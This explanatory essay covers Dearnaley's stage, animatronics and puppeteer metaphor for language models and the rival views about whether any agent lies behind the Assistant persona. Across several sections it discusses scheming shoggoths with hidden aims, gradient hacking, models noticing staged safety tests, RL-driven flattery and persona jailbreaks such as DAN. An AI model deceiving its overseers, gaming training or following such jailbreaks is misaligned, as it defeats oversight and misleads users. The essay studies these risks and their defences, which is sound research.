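# "Goodbye, Shoggoth": RogerDearnaley's stage, animatronics and puppeteer metaphor for language models

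## Why the post set out to replace the shoggoth image

RogerDearnaley published the essay *Goodbye, Shoggoth* on the web forum LessWrong in January 2024. It proposes a metaphor for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The metaphor consists of a stage, the animatronic figures that perform on it, and a puppeteer. Dearnaley meant it to replace the older picture of the shoggoth, a shapeless monster holding up a smiley-face mask. The monster stood for the language model and the mask for the polite assistant that users meet.

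That picture was from the start a comment on how developers make chat models, so the process needs a short account first.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with an enormous quantity of text, which developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). A neural network is trained to predict each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that really came next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and very large when p is close to 0. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This process continues for a trillion tokens or more.

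Predicting the next token is harder than it sounds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks what 347 × 28 is and then starts on a worked solution. To predict the working, a network needs the procedure for long multiplication. By the same reasoning, it needs some model of the people in a forum quarrel to predict the next reply. This first phase of training, called pre-training, produces a base model. The base model can also generate text if one draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the context (the model's input text) and runs the network again, repeating these steps for as long as one likes.

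A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers can get a crude assistant from it by formatting the context as a dialogue and letting the model write the assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which researchers did this by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

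Commercial chat models go through more training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of dialogues that show the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model writes replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. When the ratings come from people, or from a second model that imitates people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RL is the first phase that rewards the network for the effect of what it writes, whereas the earlier phases only train it to predict existing text. All this training produces the Assistant, the character that a chat model presents by default.

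### The monster and the mask

H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931 and published in 1936, describes shoggoths as masses of protoplasm with eyes that form and dissolve. A race of extraterrestrials bred them as slaves that could take whatever shape the work required, but the shoggoths eventually destroyed their masters.

The comparison between neural networks and shoggoths dates to 2015, according to *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci's scholarly history of the meme. That year, a Reddit user looked at a many-eyed, slug-like image from a Google network and asked whether the machine had created a shoggoth. The Reddit user meant the image, but the drawing that Dearnaley wanted to retire uses the shoggoth to represent the model itself. A Twitter user, @TetraspaceWest, posted that drawing on 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, in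 reply to someone who had called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, a mirror whose truth people could not accept. It shows two nearly identical tentacled creatures in crude black outline. The left one is labelled "GPT-3", and the right one, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", has a small smiling mask.

In February 2023 another user, @anthrupad, turned the joke into a diagram of training stages. Arrows linked the creature's body to pre-training, a pinkish human face to supervised fine-tuning, and a yellow smiley to RLHF. In *What’s With the Shoggoths?*, a video lesson for a course on post-training, Lambert calls this the most-shared version.

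People interpreted the picture in two ways. One interpretation, which its maker intended, was that the model's workings are alien. @TetraspaceWest told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that the creature stood for "something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand", and that the comparison did not have to imply anything evil or sentient. O'Toole (2024) reproduces the exchange in *Meme in AI*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On this interpretation, the drawing is a warning against judging the model's workings by its outward behavior, and it leaves open what those workings are.

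In the other reading, there is an agent behind the mask. O'Toole's own explanation, that the mask lets the creature pretend to care about people, implies such an agent. Farrell and Shalizi recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages about wanting to be free and alive, a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong and one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, wrote on Twitter about the motivation the "actual shoggoth" might have. Marks and colleagues later used the name "masked shoggoth" for this view, in which the model plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

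Lovecraft's novella can support either reading. Lambert summarizes its shoggoths as servants that gradually developed minds of their own and rebelled, which fits the second reading. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on the meme's literary source, supports the first by pointing out that the novella gives no motive for the revolt and treats it as something close to a malfunction.

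The choice still matters because it affects what we can infer from the Assistant's good behaviour. If the Assistant is a mask worn by an agent with its own aims, its good behaviour is almost no evidence about the agent, which would keep the mask on for as long as that served it. If the workings are merely strange, good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that nobody understands well, but there is no schemer to look for.

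### Simulator theory

Dearnaley's metaphor is based on the theory in "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published on LessWrong in September 2022, three months before the shoggoth drawing appeared. The essay explains base models without assuming that there is anyone behind the mask.

Earlier writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, had sorted possible AIs into a few types, such as agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out commands. janus compared GPT with each type and concluded that it could behave like any of them but didn't belong to any type. This is because pre-training favours whatever matches the text, which includes the words of people who are mistaken and people with opposing goals, as well as many dates and page headings that have no goals. A network that predicts all this well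 has to be able to produce a liar or a fool when the context calls for one.

janus's word for such a network was a simulator. The people and processes that appear in its output were "simulacra"; most writers now say personas. The comparison is with physics. The laws of physics govern every atom of a student sitting an exam, yet when the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are weak in algebra. A different student, under the same laws, passes. Conway's Game of Life makes the same point in miniature. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and on it a small pattern, the glider, travels diagonally across the board. The glider moves and the rules do not. Whether GPT has goals, or knows algebra, is therefore an ambiguous question until one says whether it concerns the network or the character that the network is currently producing.

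The model therefore doesn't favor any character. It will continue a story to the hero's death as readily as to his triumph if the story so far points that way, and a character stops existing when the scene changes. janus stated this as the thesis that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit.

Pre-training does not encourage the behaviour janus would expect from an agent whose only goal is to predict well. Such an agent would steer towards text that is easy to predict, and it would resist shutdown because it could not predict anything while switched off. In pre-training, the network assigns probabilities and SGD corrects it, but its guess does not affect which passage comes next, so it never takes an action whose consequences could be rewarded. This is a strong argument about what the training pushes towards,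 but a weaker one about what must be inside any network that the training happens to find. janus accordingly limited the claim to models that have in fact taken on the prediction objective and no other.

Dearnaley accepts the theory and compares language models with a model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained on decades of weather data. That model also learns to predict what comes next, but it simulates weather, so nobody would expect it to be deceitful or ambitious. Dearnaley infers that a language model's characters scheme or flatter because the training text came from people and the characters they invent. His example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He holds that a base model of any size is not itself sycophantic, although some of its characters will be, since some people are.

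The comparison rightly separates the training method from the training data, but it does not prove that all of a text model's motives are copied from people. Dearnaley grants that SGD might also produce small goal-seeking processes that copy nobody, and proposes looking for them in the weather model, where there are no imitation humans to confuse the search. Finding none there would be reassuring, though goals are less useful for predicting storms than for predicting people.

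Janus's theory soon became linked with the shoggoth drawing. In January 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained janus's essay to a wider audience and, as Goujon and Ricci recount, identified GPT models directly with Lovecraft's creatures. Lambert notes that two of Alexander's section headings were about the maskless shoggoth on the left and the masked one on the right. The drawing fit the theory awkwardly because it showed an animal, which has wants, while janus had described something like a law of nature.

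### Masks all the way down

The title of a March 2023 LessWrong post by Robert_AIZI begins *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* and goes on to ask why it should not be masks all the way down. Robert_AIZI thought the shoggoth drawing improved on the naive belief that the AI is its friendly face, but suspected that it made a second mistake by assuming that one of the model's characters is its real identity. The post compared this to a shell game, in which a swindler takes bets on which of three shells hides a ball that is under none of them. The shells are the characters and the ball is the model's real identity. Robert_AIZI agreed that a language model could play a shoggoth, but asked why that role would be any truer than the helpful assistant. The post proposed "a giant pile of masks" instead, some good and some bad, some easy to reach and some hard, with no true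 one among them.

Robert_AIZI also argued that superhuman performance need not come from a single superhuman mind underneath. One mask might be brilliant, such as a simulated John von Neumann, or the model might switch to the best mask for each job or blend several. Suppose that a scientist would answer a multiple-choice question with A or B, a doctor with A or C, and a poet with A or D. A mixture of the three would settle on A, which none of them would have settled on alone.

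Commenters disagreed about what "shoggoth" meant. One said it was just the process that predicts tokens accurately, which speaks no English and can be seen in the probabilities, not the text. Robert_AIZI mostly accepted that but doubted that such a process deserved to be called a mind. He asked what its goal would be if a model became a benevolent ruler whenever the first word of the prompt had an even number of letters, and a maker of endless paperclips whenever the number was odd. Another commenter thought that current models were harmless enough in this respect, but that in a much more capable model the process that selects the characters would acquire goals and be able to puppet those characters. Someone else pointed out that "having a goal" could mean two things: that the network's behaviour has the effect of predicting well, or that the network holds an internal representation of a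 target and steers by it. A drawing of a monster doesn't help distinguish the two.

Dearnaley answered in the comments that he had always pictured the creature as made of masks, and that its many eyes were there to show this. Gwern, another commenter, objected that masks do no computing. In *Goodbye, Shoggoth* Dearnaley repeats his answer, describing the creature as "made of living masks: masks of people", and concedes that this is not the monster Lovecraft described. He writes that the image had repeatedly guided his thinking, and that it is useful if one remembers that a shoggoth is a shapeshifter. He suggests that it also helps to have spent time with base models, which he recommends.

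The shoggoth image works for people who already know what a base model is like, but the people who most need a metaphor don't. They see one creature and may assume it has one mind with one set of wishes. On Dearnaley's account, the base model is inanimate and has no goals, while the characters it produces have many goals, often conflicting ones, and can lie as well as humans do. Assistant training then makes some characters more likely to appear than others. When a single creature stands for all of this, a reader can easily attribute a character's malice to the network, or take the network's indifference as proof that its characters are harmless. Dearnaley therefore wanted a metaphor with separate parts, and worked it out in conversation with Quentin Feuillade-Montixi. Dearnaley came up with the stage and the animatronics, and Feuillade-Montixi came up with the puppeteer. Dearnaley invited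 readers to rewrite the metaphor if they could find a version that worked better for them.

The post appeared on 9 January 2024 and did not attract much attention. It had 49 points, LessWrong's tally of readers' weighted votes, in the list of links under Robert_AIZI's question. "Simulators" had 689 about three and a half years after it appeared. Dearnaley quoted the post at length in a later essay on the evidence for simulator theory, but others have tended to cite earlier work. Lambert quotes Dearnaley's remark about the eyes from the 2023 comment thread. Marks and colleagues, who do not claim that their account of personas is original, list janus among their predecessors but not Dearnaley.

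## What the stage, the animatronics and the puppeteer stand for

In Dearnaley's metaphor, the stage is the base model, the animatronics are the characters it simulates, and the puppeteer is the consistent bias that assistant training leaves on those characters. After developers train the model, someone gives it the opening of a play, which may be a hotel review, an instruction manual or a quarrel in a chat room. Animatronics appear and act out the play until the text ends or the context is full. New ones can enter partway through, with user names and timestamps if that kind of text has them.

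### The stage

*Goodbye, Shoggoth* calls the stage inanimate because a base model only predicts tokens. Dearnaley compares the model to a professional gambler at Mad Libs, the fill-in-the-blanks story game. The only danger he sees in a base model that nobody is running is that someone could steal and misuse its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

There is an obvious worry about this. The training text is full of liars, and a network that learns to simulate liars might turn the skill on its own training. Two terms from the alignment literature cover what could go wrong. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, and perhaps that it is in training. Gradient hacking is a system's steering of the updates that training makes to it, for instance to protect a goal. Dearnaley argues that pure next-token training can produce neither, and his reasons depend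 on the text from which each prediction starts. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the penalties on the single tokens add up to

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to n.

During training, the network predicts each token from the true preceding text, regardless of its earlier guesses. A simulated schemer can therefore depart from the training text by at most one token, and SGD corrects that departure.

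The training text may well include a passage in which a character wonders whether it is a simulation inside a language model's training run. The answer is yes when a network in training reads the passage and no when a person does, but the text is the same in both cases, so Dearnaley concludes that a network cannot get better at telling the difference. His case against gradient hacking is that a network could cheat on this penalty only by lowering it, and the only way to lower it is to put more probability on the right token, which is the job the network was meant to do.

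As with janus's version of the argument, a hidden disposition is harder to rule out if it doesn't increase L. L depends only on the probabilities the network assigns on the training text, so two networks that agree there have the same L, even if one of them would start writing "paperclip" on text unlike any it had met. Dearnaley rules out such a network only by assuming that SGD produces no goal-seekers other than copies of humans, an assumption he proposed checking in the weather model. If the assumption holds, anything bad in the model came from the training text. Otherwise, the stage could contain something that is neither scenery nor character. Dearnaley doubted that gradient hacking was possible under SGD, short of exploiting a bug, and left the question to learning theorists. In a more recent comment, he says only that it is generally agreed to be much easier under RL.

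### The animatronics

Dearnaley treats the characters as agents that can plan ahead, at least until the context ends. They take their motives from the people in the training text, so a simulated swindler doesn't need to be intelligent enough to invent deceit.

Dearnaley finds some comfort in this, because people have long experience of human vices and fairly workable remedies for them, such as salaries, guilt and the police. Feuillade-Montixi, commenting on the post, was less sure, because he thought a network might extract a general pattern from human failings and extend it to misbehaviour no human has shown. Dearnaley called this a good point, but he had mostly wanted to correct a habit on LessWrong of assuming that such agents would be wholly alien.

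Dearnaley chose dolls over actors because an actor has a mind beneath the role, while he holds that the stage has none, and because a doll is visibly a copy. The network imitates what a person would write, using different machinery and much less computation than a brain. Human psychology therefore predicts the character well until the imitation fails and the character loses track of the plot or contradicts itself in a way no person would. In January 2024 he rated these characters about as reliable as someone slightly drunk, though they could already write flawless iambic pentameter or a technical manual in haiku. He thought that more powerful stages might be more reliable.

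The word "animatronics" also reflects Dearnaley's belief that the characters feel nothing and have no moral standing. He reasons that they are crude simulations of outward behaviour, not detailed emulations of a brain. This claim is contestable, and a reader can reject it and still accept the rest of the metaphor.

Dearnaley prefers the image of a troupe of dolls to that of a television, even though one system produces all the characters, because the characters can believe different things. If one character in a story hides a letter and another searches for it, the model has to keep track of who knows what to continue the story well, and the two characters act on different information towards opposed ends. Dearnaley counts them as separate agents to the extent that the model gets this right. Feuillade-Montixi doubted that there were really two detached minds in such a scene. Dearnaley replied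 that, as he recalled, GPT-4 did about as well as an eight-year-old on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, and that he expected later models to improve.

The characters share their faults because the network builds all of them from the same parts. Dearnaley's example is that language models of the time could have trouble recognizing that "A is B" sometimes implies "B is A". Every character they simulate has the same trouble. If the network never learned some fact, no character can supply it except by a lucky guess. So a panel of simulated experts is a poorer check than a panel of real ones, whose blind spots differ more.

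A simulated character starts as a sketch. Unlike the facts about a real stranger, most of the facts about the character don't exist yet. Suppose a story opens with a woman ordering coffee. She has no particular job until the model samples one, and a second run from the same opening may give her a different one. Each detail then joins the context and limits what can plausibly follow, so the character becomes more definite as the text gets longer.

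Feuillade-Montixi objected that, in his experience, the characters were very unstable and began to change as soon as one looked at them, although chat models were somewhat steadier. In an earlier discussion he had suggested the term "animatronic metamorph". Dearnaley replied that the theory predicts sharpening as long as the whole conversation fits into the context and the model can recall it. The character does drift when a conversation outgrows the context and the software drops the early part, and Dearnaley added this to the post. He compares the drift to a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is always its present value. Such a process has no preferred direction but can end up far from where it began.

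Forgetting explains only part of Feuillade-Montixi's objection. He was also thinking of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, in which a character changes because of what the user has just added. In recent comments, Dearnaley has moved a little towards his position, citing drift in long conversations as evidence that a chat model's default character is less fixed than a human's.

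Some novels have narrators who lie or misunderstand what they see. To predict such a novel well, a model has to represent both the narrator's beliefs and the intentions of the writer, who wants readers to see through the narrator. Dearnaley pictures the writer as an additional, ghostly animatronic above the visible ones. It may have no lines, but it pulls the strings of the narrator and the characters. He later bases the puppeteer on this figure.

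### Confident false answers and Honest Joe

Chat models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with apparent certainty, which is usually called hallucination. Dearnaley gives the example of a model wrongly reporting that a drummer died in the kind of swimming-pool accident that has killed other drummers. He explains hallucination by separating what the stage can predict from how a character talks.

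Here is an invented case. The context is a medical consultation, in which the patient has described her symptoms and the doctor is about to answer. The stage puts 40 per cent on disease A, 35 per cent on B and 25 per cent on C. It also puts 95 per cent on the doctor naming the disease flatly and 5 per cent on a "perhaps". The split over diseases comes from what the network failed to learn about medicine, whereas the 95 per cent comes from how doctors speak. Suppose that the 40, 35 and 25 are accurate, so that each disease is the true one that often. If the model draws its answer at random in those proportions, the chance of naming the right disease is

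0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345.

The simulated doctor sounds sure 95 per cent of the time but is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Always choosing the most likely disease would raise its success rate to 40 per cent without changing how sure it sounds.

In this metaphor, a character says a word such as "perhaps" when the stage predicts that this particular person would say it, which may be unrelated to how uncertain the stage's own prediction is. The stage can also simulate a character with less knowledge than it has, such as a quack who is wrong about a well-known disease.

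Dearnaley says that guessing at facts and expressing doubt are unconnected by default. That is a little too strong, since people hedge more on hard questions and a network that predicts text well will learn when they do. But it learns when people are unsure, which can differ from when its own guesses are unreliable. The simulated doctor will probably hedge on a question that divides doctors, but he will sound certain, and may well be wrong, when any doctor would know the answer and the network doesn't.

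Developers can try to train an assistant that expresses doubt exactly when the network's prediction is uncertain. Dearnaley thought this was possible because the network has an internal measure of its uncertainty, but he expected it to be hard because a base model has never had to behave that way. In January 2024 he saw only limited progress.

His other example is about characters who turn out to be the opposite of what they seemed. LessWrong writers call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. A smiling man in a cheap suit walks up to a customer at a used-car dealership and introduces himself as Honest Joe. He may be honest, or he may be only as honest as the average used-car salesman. He would introduce himself the same way in either case, so a model continuing the scene has to leave both possible. A character like this may turn out to be dishonest at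 any later point, most likely where it suits the plot, such as when he first picks up a loaded gun or a bag of gold. The change is mostly from seemingly honest to dishonest, because liars can pass for honest for a long time and the reverse is rare. The many stories about evil twins in the training text add to the effect.

### The puppeteer

Fine-tuning can also change the stage without adding a puppeteer. Dearnaley imagines a prankster who spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open base model on all of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for trolling. Each example changes the network more than it would have in pre-training, and the stage ends up producing mostly anonymous trolls.

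The model still has most of its old knowledge. Given the first paragraphs of an academic paper, it might continue the paper, perhaps less well than before, or with some trolling mixed in. It might also treat the paper as something a user had pasted into 4chan and write the mockery that would follow. In Dearnaley's metaphor, this model is a stage with a narrower, less pleasant cast of animatronics and no puppeteer.

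For assistant training, by contrast, people write the example dialogues specially. Dearnaley imagines that a company with a very large budget hires Stephen King to write all the assistant's replies, with researchers to look up the facts. After training, nearly every assistant the model produces is a character written by King. The assistants may differ between conversations, but someone who knew his books might occasionally recognise a turn of phrase. The model now simulates King as the author behind almost every answer, just as it simulated an author behind the narrator of a novel. Dearnaley calls this simulated author the puppeteer. He adds that a sufficiently thorough prompt could still bring in Dean Koontz as the author instead.

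Dearnaley counts King as a puppeteer but not 4chan, although 4chan also has a recognisable manner. The reason given is that "all of 4chan" is a short and complete description of the training set, while a hand-made set embodies many detailed decisions, and small flaws in them can show in the model's behaviour. One could add that 4chan's posts have thousands of authors with no common purpose, while King's assistants share one. Either way, the difference is one of degree, and Dearnaley draws the line where users have reason to ask what the author was like.

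In practice, some people in a company set policy and many others write examples and score answers, so the replies are not the work of one famous novelist. Dearnaley thinks organisations have something like personalities and that a large set of examples can reflect one, so the usual puppeteer is a simulated organisation. A simulated organisation is harder to picture than a simulated Stephen King, but it is still a copy of something human.

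Reinforcement learning can strengthen habits that score well but that nobody would have written down as an example. It therefore makes the puppeteer part human author and part inhuman product of the scoring, in unknown proportions. Dearnaley likens the process to random brain surgery in which the surgeons keep whatever changes seem to help.

Dearnaley argues that training raises the probability of a whole category of characters who are mostly helpful, honest and harmless, and he warns against imagining a single helpful character that the model reliably produces. Which character appears still depends on the context. The Waluigi effect could even give the distribution two peaks, one for good assistants and a smaller one for their evil twins.

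A well-known jailbreak told the model that it was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and explained what that meant, which made the model much more likely to produce a rule-breaking character. Developers responded by adding similar prompts, followed by refusals, to the training examples. Dearnaley argues that such repairs cover only the prompts somebody has thought of. Even if 99.99 per cent of the assistants that appear under ordinary use were free of deceit, that figure would not apply to a prompt nobody has tried. He still held this view in 2026, when he wrote that Claude the model "contains multitudes" and that its usual persona is merely the default.

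### How the two inventors differed

The metaphor came out of a disagreement in the comments under *Studying The Alien Mind*, an essay Feuillade-Montixi published on 5 December 2023. The essay treated language models as alien minds and proposed studying them roughly as biologists study animals. Dearnaley objected to calling the part that predicts tokens a "mind", because the word suggests goals. He thought the word fit the many simulated minds instead, and offered the stage and its animatronic actors as a better picture.

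Feuillade-Montixi liked the picture but thought it was too early to say whether there was only a scene with actors or "actually a puppeteer behind". Dearnaley answered that assistant training makes the stage more complicated, so that it produces one helpful actor by default, but he called this "just a tendency". Feuillade-Montixi agreed that a base model has no puppeteer, but suspected that fine-tuning a chat model does something more complicated than build a tendency.

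Dearnaley did not want to make something sound like an adversary in a discussion of AI risk if it was not one. But as he worked through the case of RL, he wrote that he had just talked himself into accepting the puppeteer "if RL was used". RL searches for whatever raises the score, and what it finds can work against the people doing the scoring, as flattery does. For models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, he kept his original description, a shift in the stage's probabilities, reasoning that such a model flatters users only if its examples contain flattery. They may well contain it if another chat model wrote them. He then proposed writing the idea up together.

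The post that appeared five weeks after Feuillade-Montixi's essay goes further than this compromise, because it gives Stephen King's model a puppeteer even though that model has had no RL. "Puppeteer" can therefore mean either an author's manner showing through in the characters, which is familiar and may be harmless, or the product of a search for high scores, which first persuaded Dearnaley to accept a puppeteer. Readers need to know which kind a model has before they can judge whether to worry about it.

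Feuillade-Montixi gave his own, more specific version of the puppeteer in a comment on the finished post. He described it as a character between the simulator and the role, so that the model no longer simulates X directly but simulates Y simulating X. He feared that fine-tuning might leave a model with a single Y behind every X, while developers chose only the X and left the Y to chance. Dearnaley agreed that there are two layers whenever a model simulates both an author and the author's characters. But he had written in the post that enough prompting can always produce a scene without the puppeteer, or with a different one. If Feuillade-Montixi's fear is right, such a prompt would change the role while the same Y continued to play it.

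## Is anyone behind the assistant? Competing answers

Feuillade-Montixi feared that a single hidden character might play every role a chat model takes on. Other writers have drawn different conclusions from much the same facts about training. Some concluded that no such character exists, and others that the Assistant itself has become the one playing the roles.

### Role-play all the way down

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make the clearest argument that nobody is behind the assistant, using a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Unlike a person, who would pick an object and stick to it, the chatbot picks nothing and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot may name an elephant. If the user regenerates that reply,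 it may name a giraffe, which fits the same answers just as well. Had the model settled on an elephant at the start, it would have named an elephant both times.

Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is like the object in the game, because the model never commits to a single one. This is also why Dearnaley's animatronics start as sketches. They conclude that a base model has no true voice and that "it is role-play all the way down", so their answer to Robert_AIZI's question of whether there are masks all the way down is yes. They take a jailbroken chatbot's threats against its user as evidence that the training text contained people who make threats, not that an entity had been hiding its agenda.

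They note that the model could easily avoid the twenty-questions result by writing the object down in a monologue that the user does not see. Models that reason in hidden text before replying can do this. A larger limit is that their argument is about the base model, before any RL, so it leaves open whether RL puts somebody behind the roles. They also concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less once a chatbot can act on the world. For example, a chatbot playing a blackmailer can send real emails if it has an email account.

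### A lasting character in the weights

*A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2024), starts from trained chat models, especially Claude, and finds something more permanent in them. The surface layer consists of reflexes, such as a stock refusal set off by certain words. Kulveit compares them to a waiter who hears "enjoy your meal" and answers "you too". Beneath it is a character layer with stable traits and intentions. Kulveit thinks Claude is consistent in the same way as Gandalf, who is very unlikely to announce near the end of *The Lord of the Rings* that magic is superstition and that Gondor should industrialise. The deepest layer, the predictive ground, models the user as well as Claude and does not have values as characters do.

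In Dearnaley's metaphor, each conversation draws a new assistant from a distribution. Kulveit instead thinks of the character as a lasting pattern in the weights that shows through other roles, so that Socrates as played by Claude is still recognisably Claude. About a year later, he added that such characters had proved deeper than "just any role". He compared them to a person's ordinary self, because a brain can imagine many people but one of them is privileged and can steer the rest. A novel-length prompt full of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests may still outweigh the character.

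One could say, in Dearnaley's terms, that training has made one animatronic overwhelmingly likely. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour in ordinary conversations, but they differ over text that is not the Assistant's. If a character can steer the model, that text should show signs of its influence.

Kulveit based his model on long experience of talking to Claude, wrote the post with Claude's help, and says nobody has the tools to verify a psychology of this kind. He also worries that the ground layer might become a "Player" that decides what the character notices, which would bring the shoggoth back. In a safety experiment, for example, the character might reason earnestly about its situation while the ground layer had already registered that the situation was staged. He hopes current models contain no such Player, or at least not a fully awake one.

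### From the shoggoth to the operating system

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, arrange the possible answers by how much agency each attributes to the network itself. Agency here roughly means having preferences about the future and acting to fulfil them. The masked shoggoth has the most agency, and could use the Assistant to pursue goals that no human shares, much as an actor playing Hamlet could have Hamlet demand higher pay for actors. At the opposite extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and only the Assistant has agency. A looser version of this view allows for simple additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking.

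The router, a mechanism that chooses which character appears, falls between these extremes. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer then trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads its users even though Bob is honest and Alice is never asked. A router could similarly pursue users' attention by switching characters until one held it, even if no character wanted attention. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be much cruder than the characters, to have a "goal" that people could guess from the training, and to act only through a character.

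They also consider humanlike figures who might stand between the network and the Assistant. One is an actor, a persona who plays the Assistant and may not do so faithfully. Another is an author, who may have plans for the Assistant that it doesn't know about. Or there may be only a narrative, with nobody's psychology behind it. In a story like *Breaking Bad*, a sincerely helpful character goes bad because the plot requires it.

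Dearnaley's metaphor fits this range fairly well, although the mapping is an interpretation that neither text makes. His stage corresponds to the operating system, and his Stephen King puppeteer to the author. Feuillade-Montixi's version, in which the model simulates Y simulating X, is closer to the actor. The puppeteer that RL produces is harder to place. If RL has only taught the network to select whichever assistant scores well, the puppeteer is a router. If RL has made something that plans for its own ends, the puppeteer is a shoggoth, which the metaphor was meant to replace. In *Goodbye, Shoggoth* Dearnaley holds that a puppeteer can no more control the stage than a person can control the laws of physics, so even this puppeteer would have less control than the full shoggoth, which runs the whole performance.

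The answers differ mainly on whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's character could predict what the whole system will do. On the operating-system view they could, except for faults in the simulation, such as miscounting the letters in a word. They could also do so if an actor played the Assistant and never broke character. But a shoggoth, an unfaithful actor, a plot or a router could make the system behave in ways they didn't expect. If understanding the character is enough, making a chat model safe comes down to giving one humanlike character good intentions.

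Marks and colleagues see reasons to expect that it is nearly enough. A pre-trained network already has flexible machinery for simulating agents, and chat training rewards behaviour that a helpful person could show. Adapting that machinery is therefore easier than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution reshaped the same forelimb bones for different vertebrates. However, networks with no pre-training have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through RL alone, without copying humans. More RL gives a language model more opportunity to develop agency of that sort. Marks and colleagues' impression is that their account predicted behaviour no less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this later training.

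### What a model writes when the Assistant is not speaking

An agent with aims of its own might reveal them in text outside the chat format, but usually no such aims appear. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that open a turn in a chat. The model treated the words as part of a programmer's notebook file and, as a base model might, filled in the file's technical settings instead of writing a poem. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. It is weaker evidence against a shoggoth that waits for a good opportunity to act, since such an agent would have nothing to gain from a notebook file.

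There are exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given the start of a document on making anthrax, again without any chat format.

The coin-flip test is a more systematic exception. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offers two tasks, to be decided by a coin flip, and stops just before the result. The model then has to finish the user's sentence, which is far from anything its chat training covered. In one example, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

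The full test paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones, once with the preferred task on heads and once with it on tails, for a total of 50 prompts. Marks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", scaled to add up to 1. The trained model gave a probability well over half to the outcome assigned to the preferred task. The base model from which Anthropic had trained it typically gave about half to each outcome.

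A pure predictor would have no reason to favour either side of the coin, so the result counts against the strict operating-system view. Marks and colleagues think several other views can explain it. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, as in the shoggoth view. It may have learned to continue any story in the way the Assistant would like, which is the narrative view. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, including the simulated user, which is compatible with the looser operating-system view. The result also fits Kulveit's idea of a character that steers the model. It is awkward for Dearnaley because he defined the puppeteer by its effect on the assistants, and here the effect extends to the user's lines and the outcome of the coin flip.

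The fifty prompts recombine ten tasks and concern one model, so the evidence is narrower than their number suggests. When the disliked task is harmful, as in the example, a trained aversion to harmful text would produce the same result without any preference between tasks.

### What stays the same when the role changes

Another approach is to give a model many roles and compare them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles each. For every role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions and averaged the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Consultants and evaluators were close to it, while ghosts and bards were far away. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis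 as the direction from the average role to the Assistant.

Much of this structure exists before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models along the axis, the models' completions of "My job is to" increasingly described therapists and consultants. This supports Marks and colleagues' claim that training selects and refines one of the characters already in the network.

The models also leave that character easily. In simulated conversations of up to fifteen turns, they stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or editing, but drifted away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Jailbreaks that assigned a harmful persona got harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, against 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kinds of question asked plainly. To hold models in place, Lu and colleagues put a floor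 under their position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the floor. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula raises the position to τ. In the two models where they tested it, the floor cut harmful replies to these jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

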